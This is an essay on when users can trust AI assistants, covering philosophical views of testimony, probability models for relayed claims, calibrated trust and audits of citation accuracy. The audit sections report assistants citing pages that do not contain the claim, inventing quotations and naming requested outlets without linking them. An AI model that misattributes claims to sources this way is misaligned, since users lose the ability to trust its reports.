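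Iizuka classifies beliefs by what the user does with the output. Someone who takes an answer at face value regards the assistant as a testifier, while someone who adjusts it first regards the assistant as an instrument. You make the same kind of adjustment if you keep your clock ten minutes fast, see 1:55 and conclude that it is about 1:45. You can learn the time from this clock because its error is stable, but not from one that is sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast. Iizuka found that ChatGPT often translated the philosophical term "defeat" into Japanese as *haiboku*, which means losing, when the standard translation is *sokyaku*. A philosopher who knows this can correct the word and use the rest of the translation.

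People can treat each other this way too. In one anecdote, the investor Joseph Kennedy heard a shoeshine boy recommend stocks and concluded that it was time to sell. Iizuka thinks the practice suits assistants better because it isn't disrespectful to them, and because users can repeat a question with small changes and share the quirks they find.

This approach works well for the failures in the grapefruit example. A user who has noticed that an assistant tends to drop qualifications can read the false sentence "statins interact with grapefruit juice" as the true claim that at least some statins do, and then look up the one in question. But the user must identify the tendency correctly, and a model update could remove it or introduce another.

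### Reliable but unsafe

Pritchard (2026) argues in *Generative AI is untrustworthy* that generative AI fails both as a witness and as an instrument. A trustworthy informant has to present what they believe to be true, and Pritchard holds that generative AI doesn't understand its own sentences well enough to believe them. Pritchard also denies that Stella, the creationist teacher, is trustworthy. Her pupils can and should rely on what she teaches, but they would feel betrayed if they learned that she didn't believe it.

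The argument about instruments matters more to users, who mostly want to know whether they can rely on the answer. Pritchard grants that generative AI is reliable, meaning that its answers are very probably accurate, but says that it is not safe. An outcome is safe if it could not easily have failed to occur. For example, nobody should trust a parachute that opens 99 percent of the time but nearly fails on every jump because of a design flaw, even though it is reliable.

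On this view, knowledge needs safety as well. If the long odds lead you to believe that your lottery ticket has lost, you are almost certainly right. But you don't know it, because you would be wrong if just a few balls had fallen differently. You can know it by reading the result in a respected newspaper, which takes great care to print the right numbers.

Pritchard cites hallucinations, the false statements and nonexistent sources that generative AI sometimes produces, as evidence that it is unsafe. A human expert who makes a mistake was at least trying to get it right, whereas generative AI shows what Johan Fredrikzon calls "epistemic indifference". It usually gives true answers because it imitates people who do, but it gives false ones just as readily when imitation produces them. Pritchard concludes that no one can come to know something just by believing generative AI's answer.

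Indifference to the truth does not by itself make a source unsafe. A good thermometer is indifferent to the truth but could not easily be wrong, and Pritchard compares generative AI to a thermometer when discussing belief. Safety depends on how the errors arise. If they are concentrated in certain kinds of question, such as requests for obscure references, an answer about something thousands of pages agree on could be safe even though the same system gives false answers elsewhere. Whether it counts as safe then depends on whether the user's method is "believing the assistant" or "believing the assistant on well-documented questions". Pritchard assesses generative AI as a whole, but a user usually has a narrower question, such as whether to believe the assistant on a well-documented topic.

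### What retrieval and citations add

The obvious reply to Pritchard is that retrieval gives the model something besides its training to draw on. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* explains why this could help. The sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" has strong support if it comes from a calibrated test, whose logs and standards could reveal an error, but little if a model wrote it because such numbers are common in laboratory reports. The wording is the same, but in the first case the amount of lead in the sample could affect the number reported. The paper predicts that retrieval will help most when the problem was that the model lacked access to a record.

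It also sets a higher standard for what it calls corrective control. New evidence must reach the system, something sufficiently independent must check the output against that evidence, and the system must be able to locate the error and improve the answer. Retrieval mainly helps with the first requirement. With the FDA's page in its input, a model would be less likely to write that grapefruit juice is harmless with simvastatin. It might still drop the word "some", and fetching the page would not by itself catch that mistake.

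A citation can supply the missing check, but only if someone or something compares the sentence with its source. Pritchard's parachute example helps to show why. Skydivers with a main parachute and a reserve are safe, even though either could fail alone, because the reserve opens when the main one fails. With a citation, users have to click the link before they can discover that the sentence is false, so a citation nobody follows leaves the belief as unsafe as it was. A program that compared every sentence with its cited page before the user saw it would be more like a reserve, provided it didn't tend to miss the errors the model makes.

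Pritchard accepts that people can gain knowledge with the help of generative AI if they scrutinize its output and have independent support. A user who opens the FDA's page and reads the warning no longer relies on the assistant for it. The assistant has helped the user find the source, as a librarian would. Checking the source answers the objection about safety, but it takes away the convenience that led people to want a summary. It also confirms only what the source says, and the source may be wrong.

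### Knowledge and reasons the assistant lacks

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, grants that language models are increasingly reliable but doubts that reliability is enough. For Hila, a person with reflective knowledge has a true belief and can also see what justifies it. Engineers can use the Pythagorean theorem without working through a proof, but only because other people have understood one and checked each step. Language models pass on information that other people have justified, without understanding the justification themselves.

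Hila doesn't ask everyone to check everything, because nobody has the time. People rely on one another and apply the highest standards within their own areas of competence. When they don't know the reasons for a claim, they should still assess the reliability of its source. A patient could meet this standard by noticing that a warning comes from the FDA, while a pharmacist should also know about the enzyme.

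Pritchard and Hila both say that reliability isn't enough, but making assistants safe would remove Pritchard's objection to relying on them and strengthen Hila's, because people have less incentive to understand things when a machine keeps giving them correct answers. Hila presents this threat as a consequence of the theory, and it needs evidence about what users do. Citations could reduce the threat by putting the reasons one click away, but they could also increase it by reassuring people who never click.

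The model's lack of reasons doesn't imply that its users lack them too. Baggio discusses counter-closure principles, which would justify that inference. Under the one for testimony, if you know something solely because a speaker told you, the speaker must know it. This is the necessity half of the transmission view, and Stella is the standard counterexample. Under a parallel principle, if you come to understand a phenomenon solely from someone's testimony, they must understand it too. Baggio challenges this one with Federica Malfatti's case of Lilith, a teacher who denies that humans are warming the planet but explains the scientific account so well that her students come to understand it. An assistant that reports how grapefruit juice blocks CYP3A4 might likewise bring a patient to understand this, whether or not the model does.

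Baggio also argues against the corresponding principle for inference, that you can't know a conclusion unless you know the premise you drew it from. Ted Warfield's counterexample is a man with a meeting at 7 p.m. whose watch shows 2:58 when the time is 2:57. His premise that it's 2:58 is false, but he surely knows that he isn't late. Suppose instead you infer that someone in your class owns a Ford because you think Nogot does, but the owner is another classmate, Havit. Then you're right only by luck. Baggio explains the difference by asking what support each conclusion would have left if you discovered the error. The man could still rely on "it's about 2:58", but you would have no other reason to think that a classmate owns a Ford.

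Users can judge a small error in a summary by whether the correct information would support the same conclusion. Suppose an assistant says that 43 percent of US adults search for information with chatbots, when Pew's figure is 42. A reader who concludes that fewer than half do so can still know it, because the correct figure also supports that conclusion. If an assistant instead names the wrong drug, no similar truth supports the reader's conclusion.

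The counter-closure principle for testimony is also limited by the word "solely". Baggio notes that, on some theories, people never believe something solely because a speaker said it, since they also rely on what they know about the speaker. If those theories are right, the principle never applies.

### Whether users have a default right to believe

Those theories are called reductionist. According to *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists trace their view to David Hume and think you need positive reasons to consider testimony reliable. They also think those reasons can't ultimately rest on testimony, so justification by testimony reduces to perception, memory and inference.

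Global reductionists want reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable. Critics reply that nobody could check enough of it, and that anyone who tried would end up relying on more testimony to confirm what they had been told. They add that testimony is too varied to assess as a single category, since your friends are probably better informed about their own taste in music than about politics. Local reductionists ask only for reasons to trust a particular speaker on a particular occasion. Critics find even this too strict, because small children learn from their parents without such reasons, and travelers reasonably believe strangers who tell them that their hotel is three blocks away.

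A user of a citing assistant can meet the local demand more easily than the traveler can. Someone who has followed thirty links about medicines and found that the pages agree with the answers has good first-hand evidence that the assistant reports its sources accurately. This doesn't show that the sources themselves are reliable. Their pages are testimony too, and a strict reductionist would want separate reasons to trust the FDA. Asking a second assistant to confirm the first repeats the problem of Alice and Bill, and may be worse if both assistants learned from the same texts.

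Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, hold that you may believe what people tell you unless you have a reason to doubt them that has not itself been defeated. Reid thought that God or nature had disposed humans to tell the truth, to believe what they hear, and to sense when a speaker is not to be trusted. Critics say the non-reductionist view permits gullibility. In one of their examples, you see aliens drop a notebook that appears to say, in English, that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. You have no particular reason to doubt it, but it would be odd simply to believe it.

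Reid's reasons don't apply well to assistants. A language model has no natural disposition to tell the truth, although training may have pushed it in that direction. Users may also fail to sense its errors, because nobody knows, as Iizuka says, whether falsehoods from AI systems come with the same signs as falsehoods from people. Users who unconsciously treat the program as a person may use the wrong tests to decide whether to believe it.

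Adam Carter defended a non-reductionist view of ChatGPT in a 2023 talk, arguing that users can filter its output. Iizuka models this with two probabilities: *a*, that an output is true, and *b*, that the user judges it correctly, accepting it if true and ignoring it if false. The probability that an accepted claim is true is then *ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)). If the assistant is right 60 percent of the time and the user judges correctly 90 percent of the time, about 93 percent of what the user accepts will be true. If the user judges correctly only half the time, 60 percent of what they accept will be true, the same as the assistant's own accuracy. If the user judges correctly only 40 percent of the time, perhaps because the false answers sound better, 50 percent of what they accept will be true.

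Iizuka doesn't claim that real users reach 90 percent. People can't detect truth directly, so they rely on signs that go with it, and these are hard to find when a false sentence is as fluent as a true one. Much of what the reductionists wanted is also part of this defense, because it makes users' right to believe an assistant depend on having learned to spot its errors.

A hybrid view of testimony seems to fit assistants best. On one version, the hearer needs enough positive reasons to make believing the speaker not irrational, and the speaker must actually be reliable. Ordinary experience with similar questions could give a user those reasons. But the user doesn't control whether the assistant is reliable, so a sensible user may still fail to gain knowledge.

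Reductionists and non-reductionists also disagree less about assistants than about strangers, because most adults have heard that these systems make things up. Knowing this isn't enough reason to withhold belief from every answer, just as knowing that people lie isn't enough reason to withhold belief from everything they say. But it is enough when assistants often get that kind of claim wrong, and then non-reductionists will also say that the user shouldn't believe the claim without more support.

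### What the dispute changes for a user

When a claim matters and has a link beside it, none of these theories gives the user a reason not to open the page. They differ mostly over claims that people can't or won't check. Suppose someone tries a new assistant and asks when a museum closes. A non-reductionist who extends the default right to assistants will say the user may believe the answer. Someone who regards the assistant as an instrument will say the user has no record to go on, unless they have heard good things about it from others. With so little at stake, the user will probably set out for the museum either way.

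The theories differ more in their advice about asking an assistant whether it is sure. A witness who stands by a statement takes on a further commitment, and one who withdraws it has usually reconsidered it. Pritchard observes that generative AI usually retracts a false statement as soon as a user flags it. If it retracts true statements just as easily, the retraction is no evidence that the first answer was wrong. The assistant is then like an instrument whose reading changes when the user pushes on it, and the user would learn more from the cited page.

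Users also take on responsibility when they pass an answer on. Someone who tells a neighbor that pravastatin is safe with grapefruit has asserted it, whether or not the assistant did. If the claim is wrong, "the AI said so" may excuse the mistake but does not justify the claim, a distinction Sparrow and Flenady take from the philosopher John McDowell. The neighbor never saw the assistant's answer or its links, and so was trusting the user.

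## The probability that a relayed claim is true, and when checking is worth the cost

When an AI assistant cites an agency to answer a question about a medicine, the user relies on the agency to be correct and on the assistant to report it correctly. Combining the probabilities of both gives an estimate of how likely the answer is to be true, which helps the user decide when opening the link is worth the trouble.

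### One source and one relay

Let *s* be the probability that the source is right, and *f* the probability that the assistant reports it correctly. A misreport can still be true, by luck or because the model learned the right answer in training, so let *b* be the probability that a misreported claim is true. (This is not the *b* in Iizuka's formula.) The claim can then be true in two ways. The assistant may correctly report a source that is right, which has probability *f* × *s*, or it may misreport the source and produce a truth anyway, which has probability (1 − *f*) × *b*. Both can't happen at once, so the probabilities add:

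P(true) = *f*·*s* + (1 − *f*)·*b*

The numbers in the following examples are illustrative, not measurements of a real assistant. Suppose the source is right 98 percent of the time, the assistant reports it correctly 70 percent of the time, and half of all misreports happen to be true. The probability that a relayed claim is true is then 0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.5, or about 0.84. If the assistant reports correctly 95 percent of the time, the probability rises to about 0.96. A perfect source would help much less, raising the probability only to 0.85 if the assistant still reports correctly 70 percent of the time.

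The value of *b* is the hardest to guess, and it matters most when *f* is low. If the question has a yes-or-no answer and a misreport always reverses what the source said, a misreport is true only when the source was wrong, so *b* is 0.02 and only 69 percent of the first assistant's answers are true. If another assistant has the same *f* but its misreports are mostly things it remembers correctly from training, *b* might be 0.9, and 96 percent of its answers are true. A user who only wants to know whether a drug is safe has reason to prefer the assistant with the better memory, but a journalist who plans to write "the FDA says" cares about *f*, which is 0.70 for both.

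The formula also assumes that the assistant is equally likely to misreport a source whether the source is right or wrong. That may not hold if muddled pages are both less accurate and harder to summarize.

### Chains of relays

The page an assistant cites often relays a claim from another source. A news article about a medical study may be based on a university's press release, in which case the finding passes through a press officer, a journalist and the assistant before the user reads it.

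Seventeenth-century English courts accepted an attested copy of a record as proof but refused a copy of a copy. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, the philosopher John Locke drew the general lesson that "each remove weakens the force of the proof". He was criticizing people who treated an old opinion as certain because many writers had repeated it, even though it would have seemed doubtful to anyone who heard it from the first person to say it.

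If every relay reports a claim accurately with probability *f*, and a misreport is true with probability *b* wherever it occurs, then a claim that starts with probability *s* of being true has probability *b* + *f*ⁿ(*s* − *b*) after *n* relays. With *s* at 0.98, *b* at 0.5 and *f* at 0.95, the probability is 0.96 after one relay, 0.91 after three and 0.79 after ten. With *f* at 0.70, it falls to 0.66 after three.

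Locke also held that no probability can rise higher than its "first original". This holds in the formula as long as *b* is no greater than *s*. An assistant can break the rule if it cites a bad forum post but misreports it, substituting a more accurate claim from its training. The user then has a better claim than the one in the post, but a false belief about where it came from.

Writers after Locke tried to calculate how quickly testimony loses credibility as it is passed on. Hooper, in *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony* (1699), compared a report to money payable in the future. At 6 percent interest, a sum due in twelve years is worth half as much today. Likewise, if each reporter passes on 100/106 of the certainty received, half is left after twelve reporters. If each passes on 100/101, half is left after about seventy. Hooper thought written copies lost credibility far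 more slowly than spoken reports, and estimated that a single chain of manuscript copies could last seven thousand years before its credibility fell to half.

Calculations like this one treat a misreport as worthless by setting *b* to zero. Laplace did the same in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. He imagined twenty witnesses passing a story along, each with a 9/10 probability of repeating it correctly, and found that the final probability was less than 1/8. Prevost and Lhuilier, in *Mémoire sur l'application du Calcul des probabilités à la valeur du témoignage* (1797), pointed out that on a yes-or-no question a second lie restores the truth. Their formula gives a probability of just over one half for the same twenty witnesses. They added that this rarely helps with complicated facts, because two errors seldom cancel out. For example, a dose misreported twice is almost certainly still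 wrong.

In a later chapter of *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace gave a more general answer that reconciles these results. As a chain of witnesses grows, the probability of the fact falls toward its value before anyone testified. That value is one half if the claim is about which of two numbers was drawn from an urn, and one in a thousand if the urn held a thousand numbers. A claim relayed through a long chain is therefore about as probable as it would be if nobody had reported it, which is likely to be high for an ordinary claim and low for a surprising one.

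David Hume thought there must be a mistake in the argument that a claim becomes less credible each time it is relayed, because nobody would ever doubt that Julius Caesar existed, however many times printers copied the histories. *Of Unphilosophical Probability*, a section of Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*, explains that the links are all of one kind and depend on the fidelity of printers and copyists, so a reader who accepts one such step will accept the rest. This may well explain why people stay confident, but it doesn't show that they should, since Hooper's links were also all alike and credibility still fell with each one. We can be confident that Caesar existed mainly because printers make very few errors that matter and many separate lines of evidence survive. Neither reason automatically applies to a claim relayed by an assistant. Software copies a web page almost perfectly, but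 a press officer, a journalist and a language model each rewrite what they pass on, and they make different kinds of mistakes.

The order in which sources relay a claim can also matter. Phillips and Hahn (2025), in *Order Effects in Evidence Chains*, asked people whether swapping two witnesses of different reliability would change the value of hearsay. It would under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, but 49 percent thought the order made no difference, and only about a quarter identified the better order.

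Suppose 100 drugs have a dangerous interaction and 100 don't, and an accurate list identifies the ones that do. Relay A invents a warning for a tenth of the drugs that reach it without one. Relay B invents nothing but drops 40 percent of the warnings it receives. If A goes first, B receives 110 warnings and passes on 60 true ones and 6 false ones, so 91 percent are true. If A goes last, it receives 60 true warnings and adds 14, of which 4 happen to be right, so 86 percent are true. The assistant is usually the last relay before the user, so no later relay filters out what it invents.

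### Several links to one origin

Agreement between independent chains of witnesses can more than make up for the reliability lost in retelling. Prevost and Lhuilier considered two independent chains of two witnesses each, and assumed that an error by any witness makes that chain's report false. If each witness is right more than about five times in six, a claim that both chains report is more likely to be true than one reported by a single eyewitness. When each witness is right 90 percent of the time, the probability that the claim is true is about 95 percent. When each is right 80 percent of the time, it is about 76 percent. Prevost and Lhuilier attributed the gain to the number of chains, not to the retelling.

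An answer with five links often doesn't have five independent chains of sources behind it, because the links may all repeat one source. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but the agreement of a thousand followers gives a layperson no more reason to believe a claim than the guru's word alone.

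Goldman proves this with Bayes' rule. How far a piece of evidence should move you depends on how much likelier it is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose page X makes a claim, and then page Y makes it too. What Y adds is the ratio between two probabilities:

P(Y agrees | X makes the claim and it is true) ÷ P(Y agrees | X makes the claim and it is false)

If Y copies X blindly, both probabilities are 1, so their ratio is 1 and Y's report shouldn't change your confidence. A site that repeats X's true and false claims equally often, say 80 percent of the time, also adds nothing, because the ratio is still 1. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector".

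Suppose a claim starts with a 50 percent chance of being true, and a page is four times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. One page making the claim raises the probability to 80 percent. Two pages that researched it independently raise it to 94 percent, and three raise it to over 98 percent. Three pages that copied the same press release raise it only to 80 percent. If the second page has a 75 percent chance of having copied the first and otherwise did its own research, it raises the probability only from 80 to about 83 percent.

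According to Goldman, Y's agreement adds support for X's claim if Y was better placed to notice an error by X, for example because Y did a separate experiment or read X's reasons and tried seriously to find fault with them. Goldman also rejects the idea that a layperson may presume experts are independent until there is reason to think otherwise, because people in the same field so often learn from the same third party. The case against presuming independence seems even stronger on the web, where copying takes almost no effort.

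When two sources agree on an unusual detail, they may have confirmed it independently, or they may have taken it from the same place. In Laplace's example, two fairly truthful witnesses say that number 2 was drawn from an urn. If the urn held two numbers, the chance that they are right is 21/22. If it held a hundred, the chance is 2079/2080, because two liars would seldom pick the same number out of so many. Laplace assumes that the witnesses have not colluded. When two websites give the same unusual figure to the last digit, a shared origin may be the more likely explanation, and a reader can check whether both cite the same study or announcement.

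Even when pages are fully independent, their agreement has a limited effect if one assistant reports them all. Agreement raises *s*, but with *f* at 0.70 and *b* at 0.5, the probability that the claim is true can't exceed 0.85, however many good sources support it. Reading several pages might also make the assistant less likely to misreport them, but a reader can't tell from the number of links whether it did.

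### When to check

Suppose a claim has probability *p* of being true, and acting on it if it is false would cost you *L*. Without checking, your expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *L*. Checking has some cost *c*, mostly in time, and catches a falsehood with probability *d*. So you should check when

(1 − *p*)·*L*·*d* > *c*

Suppose an assistant tells a patient who drinks a lot of grapefruit juice that this is fine with a newly prescribed drug. Let *p* be 0.956, the figure for the more careful assistant. The patient would pay $10,000 to avoid the harm if the answer is wrong. Opening the cited page takes about $2 worth of time and catches half of all false answers. Checking is then worth 0.044 × $10,000 × 0.5, or $220, far more than the $2 of time, so the patient should open the link. If the other values stay the same, checking is worthwhile whenever a mistake would cost more than about $91.

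Suppose someone asks the less careful assistant what year a film came out, to settle a friendly disagreement. Here *p* is only 0.836, but avoiding the embarrassment of being wrong is worth perhaps a dollar. Even if checking would catch 90 percent of errors, it would be worth only 15 cents, less than the value of a minute of most people's time. The film answer is therefore not worth checking, even though it is almost four times as likely to be false as the earlier answer.

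The value of *d* depends on how the person checks. Opening the cited page can reveal that the assistant misreported it, but not that the page itself is wrong. Of 1,000 answers from the careful assistant, 44 are false. In 19 of these, the assistant correctly reported a mistaken source, so opening the link can catch at most 25, or 57 percent. The less careful assistant gives 164 false answers, of which 150 are misreports, so opening the link could catch up to 91 percent. As assistants get better at reporting, readers will find fewer errors by following links, and they will need a second source to catch a larger share of the errors that remain.

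For the patient, that might mean calling a pharmacist. If the call takes $10 worth of time and catches 90 percent of false answers, it is worth $396. That makes it a better choice than reading the page, even though the call costs five times as much.

*L* can also differ between an answer and its opposite. A patient wrongly told that grapefruit is safe could be harmed, while a patient wrongly warned against it would only miss out on some juice. A patient could therefore sensibly accept the warning at once but check the reassurance, even if both seemed equally likely to be true. People who pass a claim on should count the losses of everyone who may act on it, so a teacher preparing a handout has more reason to check than a student reading the same answer alone.

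The harm a mistake would cause affects whether a claim is worth checking, but not how likely it is to be true. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, and found that 11 percent deliberately adjusted their trust to the situation. One participant reported trusting the information 100 percent when it was all right to be wrong, and 70 to 80 percent when it had to be correct. This is a sensible way to decide when to check, but the percentages can't both be correct probabilities if the questions are equally hard, because the assistant doesn't become more accurate when a mistake matters less.

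The rule doesn't account for checks that mislead, which can happen when a reader misunderstands a technical page and rejects a true answer. It also assumes *p* is known, but most users have only a rough idea of it.

### Measuring calibrated trust

People's trust in an assistant is calibrated to the extent that it matches the assistant's performance. Ryser and colleagues, building on Lee and See's model, use "overtrust" for relying on a system more than its reliability warrants and "undertrust" for relying on it too little. They regard trust as a process that unfolds over time rather than a quantity to measure, and they studied it through people's own descriptions. However, a researcher who wants to know whether citations improve people's trust needs to measure it numerically.

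One method is to ask people how likely each answer in a set is to be true, then compare their ratings with the facts. Suppose three users rate the same 100 answers, of which 80 are true. Ana rates every answer at 80 percent. Ben sorts them into 80 that look sound, which he rates at 95 percent, and 20 that look doubtful, which he rates at 20 percent. Both of his ratings are accurate, since 76 of the 80 and 4 of the 20 are true. Cleo sorts the answers as Ben does but is more trusting, and rates the two groups at 99 and 60 percent.

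| Illustrative user | Average trust, all answers | Average trust, true answers | Average trust, false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Ben | 80% | 91% | 35% |
| Cleo | 91% | 97% | 68% |

Overtrust is average trust minus the share of answers that are true. It is zero for Ana and Ben and 11 points for Cleo. The difference between trust in true answers and trust in false ones measures discrimination, the ability to tell them apart. That difference is 56 points for Ben, 29 for Cleo and zero for Ana.

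Weather forecasters would call Ana well calibrated, because 80 percent of the claims she rates at 80 percent are true. But her trust doesn't help her decide which answers to check. Claim-by-claim calibrated trust also requires discrimination, and only Ben, of the three, has both.

The Brier score combines the two. It is the average squared difference between a person's rating and the outcome, counting a true answer as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower is better. Ben scores 0.07, Cleo 0.10 and Ana 0.16. Cleo trusts the answers too much, but she scores better than Ana because she can tell which ones are doubtful.

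Many experiments record only whether people accept an answer. Researchers can then compare the share of true answers accepted with the share of false answers accepted. If everyone accepts whatever they think is more likely true than not, Ben accepts 95 percent of the true answers and 20 percent of the false ones. Ana and Cleo accept everything, so a yes-or-no measure would not show the difference between them. A researcher who looked only at average trust might count a general warning that AI makes errors as a success because it lowered Cleo's average to 80 percent, even though it made neither her nor anyone else better at spotting false answers.

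### Why an average error rate is not enough

To use the relay formula, a user needs values for *f* and *s*. They can estimate *f* by following links, as auditors do on a larger scale, but this takes many checks. After 20 matches in a row, the error rate could still be as high as nearly 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 5 percent takes 59 matches in a row.

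Estimating *s* is harder, because a layperson usually can't tell whether an expert source is right. Goldman notes that some claims become easy to check later. Few people in 2000 could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will know. A source whose past predictions have come true has earned some trust on the next one, but many medical claims never become this easy to verify.

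Even a well-measured average may not apply to a particular answer. An assistant that reports its sources correctly 95 percent of the time could, out of 100 questions, be right on all 90 ordinary ones and only 5 of the 10 obscure ones. For an obscure question, the right value of *f* would then be 0.5, which lowers the probability in the earlier example from 0.96 to 0.74.

The probability that a relayed claim is true also depends on what is being claimed. Laplace imagines a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten and reports that number 79 was drawn from an urn of a thousand numbers. The report has a 9/10 chance of being true. If the same witness reports that the only white ball was drawn from an urn with 999 black ones, the chance is 9/1008, less than one percent. The chances differ because a lying witness in the first case has 999 false numbers to choose from and would rarely say 79,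 while in the second case the ball drawn is almost always black, and the only way to lie about it is to say "white".

Suppose 20 of 1,000 drugs interact with a certain food, and an assistant correctly identifies 90 percent of the drugs that interact and 90 percent of those that don't. It gives correct warnings about 18 drugs and false warnings about 98, so only 16 percent of its warnings are true. Its reassurances are right 882 times out of 884. But if a false reassurance would cost a patient $10,000, a $2 check that catches half of all errors is still worthwhile, because it would prevent an expected loss of about $11.

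## Audits of deployed assistants: do the cited pages say what the answers say?

Auditors ask several assistants the same questions, open the pages the answers cite, and judge whether each page supports the sentence that cites it. Some also judge whether the page is a suitable source. These audits can't show whether the model used the page or answered from memory, because finding that out requires experiments on the model.

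Published failure rates range from 3 percent to more than 60 percent. Assistants differ, but much of that range comes from what the auditors chose to count.

### Four search engines in early 2023

Liu, Zhang and Liang ran one of the earliest audits, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023). They asked Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat 1,450 questions each. The questions included old Google searches, new posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Thirty-four people judged the answers.

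Citation recall is the share of an answer's sentences about the world that the cited pages, taken together, fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. If an answer has three such sentences and only one has a citation, which supports it, precision is 100 percent but recall is 33 percent. In the audit, recall averaged 51.5 percent and precision averaged 74.5 percent.

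Recall is a demanding standard because Liu and colleagues required a source for every factual sentence, even "The Pope is Catholic". An obvious truth with no link counted against an assistant as much as a distorted quotation did. Precision is closer to what a reader who clicks a link wants to know, and about one link in four failed to support its sentence.

In one answer about the James Webb Space Telescope, an assistant wrote that Webb had captured the first direct image of an exoplanet, and linked to a NASA page. The page said that Webb had confirmed its first exoplanet. Someone who asked because they knew little about the telescope would probably not have noticed the difference.

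Answers that the judges found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because some systems copied or closely paraphrased web pages. Copied text nearly always matches its source but often doesn't answer the question. All four products have since changed or disappeared, so the percentages are out of date, but the two measures are still useful for reading later audits.

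### News answers that journalists judged

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test how assistants answer questions about the news. For the resulting report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages. The main statistics come from 2,709 answers to a shared set of 30 questions, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" The broadcasters collected these answers in May and June 2025 from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

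The journalists rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, added editorial comment, and context. For each criterion, they reported no issues, some issues or significant issues. They found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of answers, and a significant sourcing problem in 31 percent. Sourcing problems included links to pages that didn't contain the claim, answers with no links, and claims about sources that nobody could verify.

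| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini accounts for a large part of the overall sourcing figure. The other three assistants average 18 percent.

The wording of the questions may explain some of Gemini's result. Each broadcaster began its questions by asking for its own reporting, as in "Use DW sources where possible". Gemini often responded with phrases like "according to RTVE and other sources" while linking to a different outlet or to nothing. The journalists found incorrect or unverifiable claims of this kind in 54 percent of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4 percent of any other assistant's. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have been complying with the request in words only. People who don't name a preferred outlet might see fewer such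 claims. However, 42 percent of Gemini's answers also had no link to a specific page, which is harder to attribute to the request.

Who judges the answers also affects the results. Journalists know their employer's coverage well, so they can catch errors that an outsider would miss. Perplexity, for example, attributed three quotations to people involved in a Birmingham refuse workers' strike. The BBC's evaluator found that one was a rewording of what a union leader had said, and that the other two appeared to be made up. But a journalist may be stricter than most readers. Spain's RTVE objected when ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", because the source had suggested a lack of "preparation".

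Broadcasters also have a stake in the result, since they compete with assistants for readers. In a press release about the study, the EBU (2025) said it and its members were pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity. Canada's CBC complained about answers that drew on Wikipedia and wanted assistants to cite public broadcasters and other news media directly. The invented quotations are errors regardless of these interests, but the interests are a reason to put more weight on specific errors than on the share of answers judged "significantly" flawed.

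Accuracy varied much less among the assistants than sourcing did. The journalists found significant accuracy problems in 18 to 22 percent of each assistant's answers, including Gemini's. An assistant that is much worse at showing where its claims come from may therefore be about as accurate as its rivals.

The type of question made a large difference. Excluding sourcing problems, 47 percent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Assistants did worst on stories that had changed quickly, even when those stories had settled before anyone asked about them. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that Francis was the pope, although he had died in April. Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death. How recently the facts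 changed is a better guide to how far to trust an answer than which assistant gave it.

Assistants seem to have improved between late 2024 and mid-2025. In a similar BBC test in December 2024, 51 percent of 362 answers had a significant issue, compared with 37 percent of 237 answers in the BBC's part of the later study. But the BBC changed some methods between rounds. It used paid versions of some assistants in the first round and free ones in the second, so the real improvement may be larger.

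The EBU said in 2025 that its members wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis. No newer figures seem to have appeared by July 2026, when Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a report on an EBU event in Geneva, still gave the 45 and 31 percent figures from 2025.

### CITETRACE: 761,495 citations

In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built CITETRACE, which is far larger than the earlier audits' datasets and also measures whether sources are suitable. They took 11,200 questions from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They chose communities on subjects such as medicine, law, personal finance and home improvement, where good answers need expertise and companies have an interest in what people believe. Between March 26 and April 9, 2026, they put every question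 to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity, all with web search turned on.

The 112,000 answers contained about 1.27 million citations. Seo and colleagues tried to download every cited page and succeeded with 58 percent of them. After removing fragments of code and other text that nobody could evaluate, they had 761,495 citations to judge.

That was too many for people to read, so a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, did the judging. It applied three tests:

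- **Support:** whether the page contains the main claim of the sentence that cites it.
- **Suitability:** whether this type of publisher is credible on this subject. Official bodies and research papers score 5 out of 5 on medicine, while blogs and forums score 1. On programming, forums score 5.
- **Purpose:** whether the page's aim fits the question. A sales page cited for a plain fact fails.

The cited page failed to support the claim in 30.6 percent of citations. In most of these cases (24.5 percent of all citations), the judge couldn't find the main claim on the page at all. In the rest, the page had related content but didn't make the claim, or made it about something else.

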